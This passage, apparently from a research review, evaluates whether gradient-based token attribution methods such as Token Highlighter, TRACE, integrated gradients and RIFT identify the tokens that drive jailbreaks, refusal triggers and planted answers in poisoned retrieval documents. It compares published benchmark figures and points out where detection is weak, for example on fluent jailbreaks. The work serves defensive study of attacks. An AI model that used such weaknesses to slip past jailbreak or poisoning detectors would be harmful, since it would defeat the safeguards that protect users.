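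This is good evidence that the influence score can help find a word that matters to an answer, but the score isn't enough by itself. With one planted document among five, the success rate fell to 0.38% at the stricter thresholds and 7.57% at the loosest ones. Much of that drop is expected because the filter rejects any answer that appears in only one document, so the drop doesn't show that the scores within the planted document were wrong. But a jailbreak is usually a single text with nothing to compare it against, so we can't infer from the 90% figure how often a jailbreak's top-ranked tokens are the right ones.

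The list of discarded tokens matters as much as the recurrence filter. When Chen and colleagues let TRACE keep punctuation, the false alarm rate on untampered documents rose from 13% to 73%. Punctuation evidently gets high influence scores in ordinary text, and Token Highlighter likewise picked out full stops and question marks in ordinary prompts. Discarding punctuation makes sense when the goal is to find an answer, but it is harder to justify for jailbreaks, because Kumar and Ahuja sometimes restored a refusal by changing the activation at a punctuation mark.

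The score also responds to answers whether they are true or false. At a middle setting, about 40% of the false alarms pointed to the correct answer. Chen and colleagues also found a false alarm rate of 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine documents supported the correct answer. In a jailbreak, too, a high score alone wouldn't distinguish the attacker's text from the request it disguises.

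A planted answer also doesn't have to be a necessary token. TRACE finds the phrase because it is repeated, but repetition makes each occurrence less necessary. If five documents all name the same wrong city, deleting the name from one leaves four, and the model may still give the wrong answer.

### Trigger words that recur across models

Does a word that triggers refusal in one model also do so in others? Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, looked for such words in 25 models. For each model, they recorded which of 30,000 prompts it refused and trained a small DeBERTa classifier to imitate its decisions. They used integrated gradients to find the three tokens that contributed most to the classifier's prediction of a refusal, then had GPT-4o-mini write new harmless prompts around them.

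Models from the same family tended to share trigger tokens. Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak" and the word fragment "ians", while Llama models had more varied triggers. Tokens related to theft and insults ranked high in several families. This fits the word lists from *EVOREFUSE*, where a refusal gradient computed on Llama-3.1-8B itself ranked words such as "Exploit" and "Fraud" near the top.

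The agreement between models may be partly an artefact of the method, because the gradients come from classifiers that imitate the models. All 25 classifiers started from the same pre-trained network, DeBERTa, and were trained on the same prompts. If DeBERTa tends to rely on certain words, that tendency could appear as agreement between the imitated models. The fragment "ians" may also rank high because of the training data. It ends the names of many groups of people, and one of the two sources of training prompts is a dataset for detecting hate speech.

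Pu and colleagues also divided each token's score by its frequency in English, which strongly favours rare tokens. For example, a token that scores 0.5 and makes up one in a thousand words gets an adjusted score of 500, while one that scores 0.01 and makes up one in a million gets 10,000. The adjustment helps identify words that are useful for writing new test prompts, but it makes the list a poor measure of how much each word contributes to refusal.

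A word's recurrence in rankings across prompts doesn't establish how large its effect is in any one prompt. When Zhang and colleagues replaced alarming words with synonyms, the words' average scores from other prompts hardly predicted how much refusal fell.

### Removing text on ordinary language tasks

Several recent studies test gradient scores on current types of language model by removing text and measuring how the output changes. The tasks are mostly answering questions, recalling facts and judging the sentiment of reviews, and hardly any of this work concerns refusal.

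Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. They first removed the top-ranked tokens, in increasing numbers, and tracked the probability of the correct next token. A good ranking should make it drop quickly. Then they removed everything except the top-ranked tokens, in which case a good ranking should keep the probability high. The overall score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were:

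| Scoring method | Recalling facts | Questions about a paragraph | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times embedding | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient was slightly better than random on facts and worse than random on the other two tasks. Integrated gradients did better than both simpler gradient scores on all three tasks. However, the test favors them because it sets embeddings to zero, and integrated gradients usually measure the change from an all-zero baseline. The last row shows the researchers' own method. It carries the target word's output vector backwards through the model, much as a gradient would, but divides the credit in fixed shares between the paths that carry content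 and those that control where it goes.

Every competing method did poorly on film reviews, where many words express the same opinion. Removing tokens at random left the model's average confidence in the right answer at about 84%, so no small group of tokens had much influence. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the poor results to this spread of evidence. A role-play that establishes its premise in several places may be more like a film review than a factual question. If so, gradient scores would be least reliable on fluent jailbreaks, in which Zhao and colleagues also found few single tokens that mattered. This is only a plausible guess, because nobody has run the test on jailbreaks.

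Tests like these can also mislead if they treat the scoring methods unequally. One popular kind keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so a method with larger scores keeps more text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) demonstrates this problem on film reviews, where random scores kept an average of 80 words and the plain gradient kept 21. The random scores then did better (0.132 against 0.087) on a measure of how well the remaining text preserves the output.

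Soft-NC, the companion measure, removes high-scoring tokens instead of keeping them. Pramanik and colleagues reported their large gains for HETA on this measure, so some of those gains may reflect the size of HETA's scores and not their accuracy.

To correct the problem, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text on average. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which preserves their order but lowers the average share from 60% to 42%. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and measure the area under the resulting curve.

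With this correction, gradient scores had a modest advantage over random scores. Huang and Chan averaged results over five tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B separately. When the test kept high-scoring tokens, the plain gradient, gradient times embedding and integrated gradients beat random scores on both models (0.50 against 0.43 on one, 0.46 to 0.47 against 0.37 on the other). When the test removed high-scoring tokens, these methods beat random scores on one model (0.86 to 0.88 against 0.78) but not on the other (0.49 to 0.50 against 0.50). On SST2, a set of short reviews, removing tokens by the plain gradient changed both models' output less than removing them at random.

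Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text. Huang and Chan do not know whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. The weak results on smaller portions matter for jailbreaks because a shortlist is useful only if its first few entries are good. Token Highlighter, for instance, weakens the top quarter of the tokens.

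### Predicting the effect of replacing one token

*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) measured the effects of individual tokens in four models of up to 4 billion parameters. The models received short prompts that contained the answer to a question. Most were artificial lookup tasks, with records such as "river: M" among filler text, and the rest were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each prompt, the researchers selected 12 tokens and replaced each one twice, using a different random token of a similar kind each time. A token's effect was the average size of the change in the model's preference for the right answer.

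The rank correlation between RIFT's scores and the measured effects was 0.52 to 0.68 across nine sets of prompts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, RIFT uses no gradients. It scores a token as 1 divided by the lowest total resistance of any route from that token to the final position through the model's attention weights. Staying at the same position adds a resistance of between 1 and 2 per layer, and jumping directly to the final position adds 2 divided by the attention weight. In a 28-layer model where staying adds 1.5, a route with a jump at a weight of 0.5 has a total resistance of 27 × 1.5 + 4 = 44.5. At a weight of 0.02, the total is 140.5.

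Gradient times embedding did poorly on the artificial tasks, reaching 0.18 to 0.33 where RIFT reached 0.52 to 0.63. The comparison slightly disadvantages gradient times embedding, which estimates the effect of shrinking a token's embedding to zero, because Jin and colleagues replaced the token instead. They also recorded the gradient norm, which is Token Highlighter's influence score, but they used it as a target for RIFT to predict rather than as a competing method. Their results therefore don't show how well the influence score would do.

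Even RIFT's success comes mostly from finding the right part of the prompt. On the artificial tasks, simply marking the tokens in the relevant records gave a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70 with the measured effects, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. Token Highlighter's highlights in GCG suffixes may also come mostly from finding the right part of the prompt.

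The measured effects are themselves noisy. Two different replacements for the same token produced rankings with an agreement of only 0.59 to 0.71. A gradient ranking could therefore differ from the results of a single round of replacements mostly because of this noise. Averaging over several replacements would give a fairer standard but would require more runs.

### Stability, recurrence and predictive accuracy

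A ranking could be reliable in three senses. It is stable if small changes in wording barely alter it. It is consistent if the same kinds of token rank high in many prompts. It is accurate if removing high-ranked tokens changes the outcome more than removing low-ranked ones. A score that always ranked the final full stop first would be stable and consistent, but deleting the full stop might have no effect. An accurate ranking could also have completely different top tokens in every jailbreak.

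Stability under rewording seems to be the least studied of these for jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues do not report whether Token Highlighter's ranking changes when a few words of a jailbreak are changed and it still works. Shilpika and colleagues cite earlier research that found token scores for language models could be unstable under paraphrase. The available tests vary the target reply instead. TRACE found the planted answer between 80.7% and 82.1% of the time over four replies, and Token Highlighter's success rate was also steady, but the highest-ranked tokens could still have changed in both cases.

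A ranking can be unstable and still be accurate. If a rewording drops one of two redundant phrases, the jailbreak then depends entirely on the other, and an accurate ranking should move that phrase up. Testing stability would therefore require removal tests on both versions of the prompt, to separate real changes in what the jailbreak depends on from noise in the score.

Most of the gradient evidence on whether the same tokens matter across prompts concerns over-refusal. For jailbreaks, it consists mainly of the few examples that Hu and colleagues printed. Zhao and colleagues tested far more jailbreaks, but by replacing tokens rather than computing gradients. They found tokens with large effects across GCG prompts but not across AutoDAN prompts, so a list of typical trigger tokens might help with optimised suffixes like GCG's but be almost useless for fluent jailbreaks like AutoDAN's.

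Researchers have tested predictive accuracy on jailbreaks only for groups of tokens, in Token Highlighter's comparison with random shrinking, and for changes to internal activations, in Kumar and Ahuja's work on LOCA. Hu and colleagues did not compare each token's influence score with the effect of removing that token. The closest figures are the correlations of 0.18 to 0.33 for gradient times embedding, from small models looking up letters in a list.
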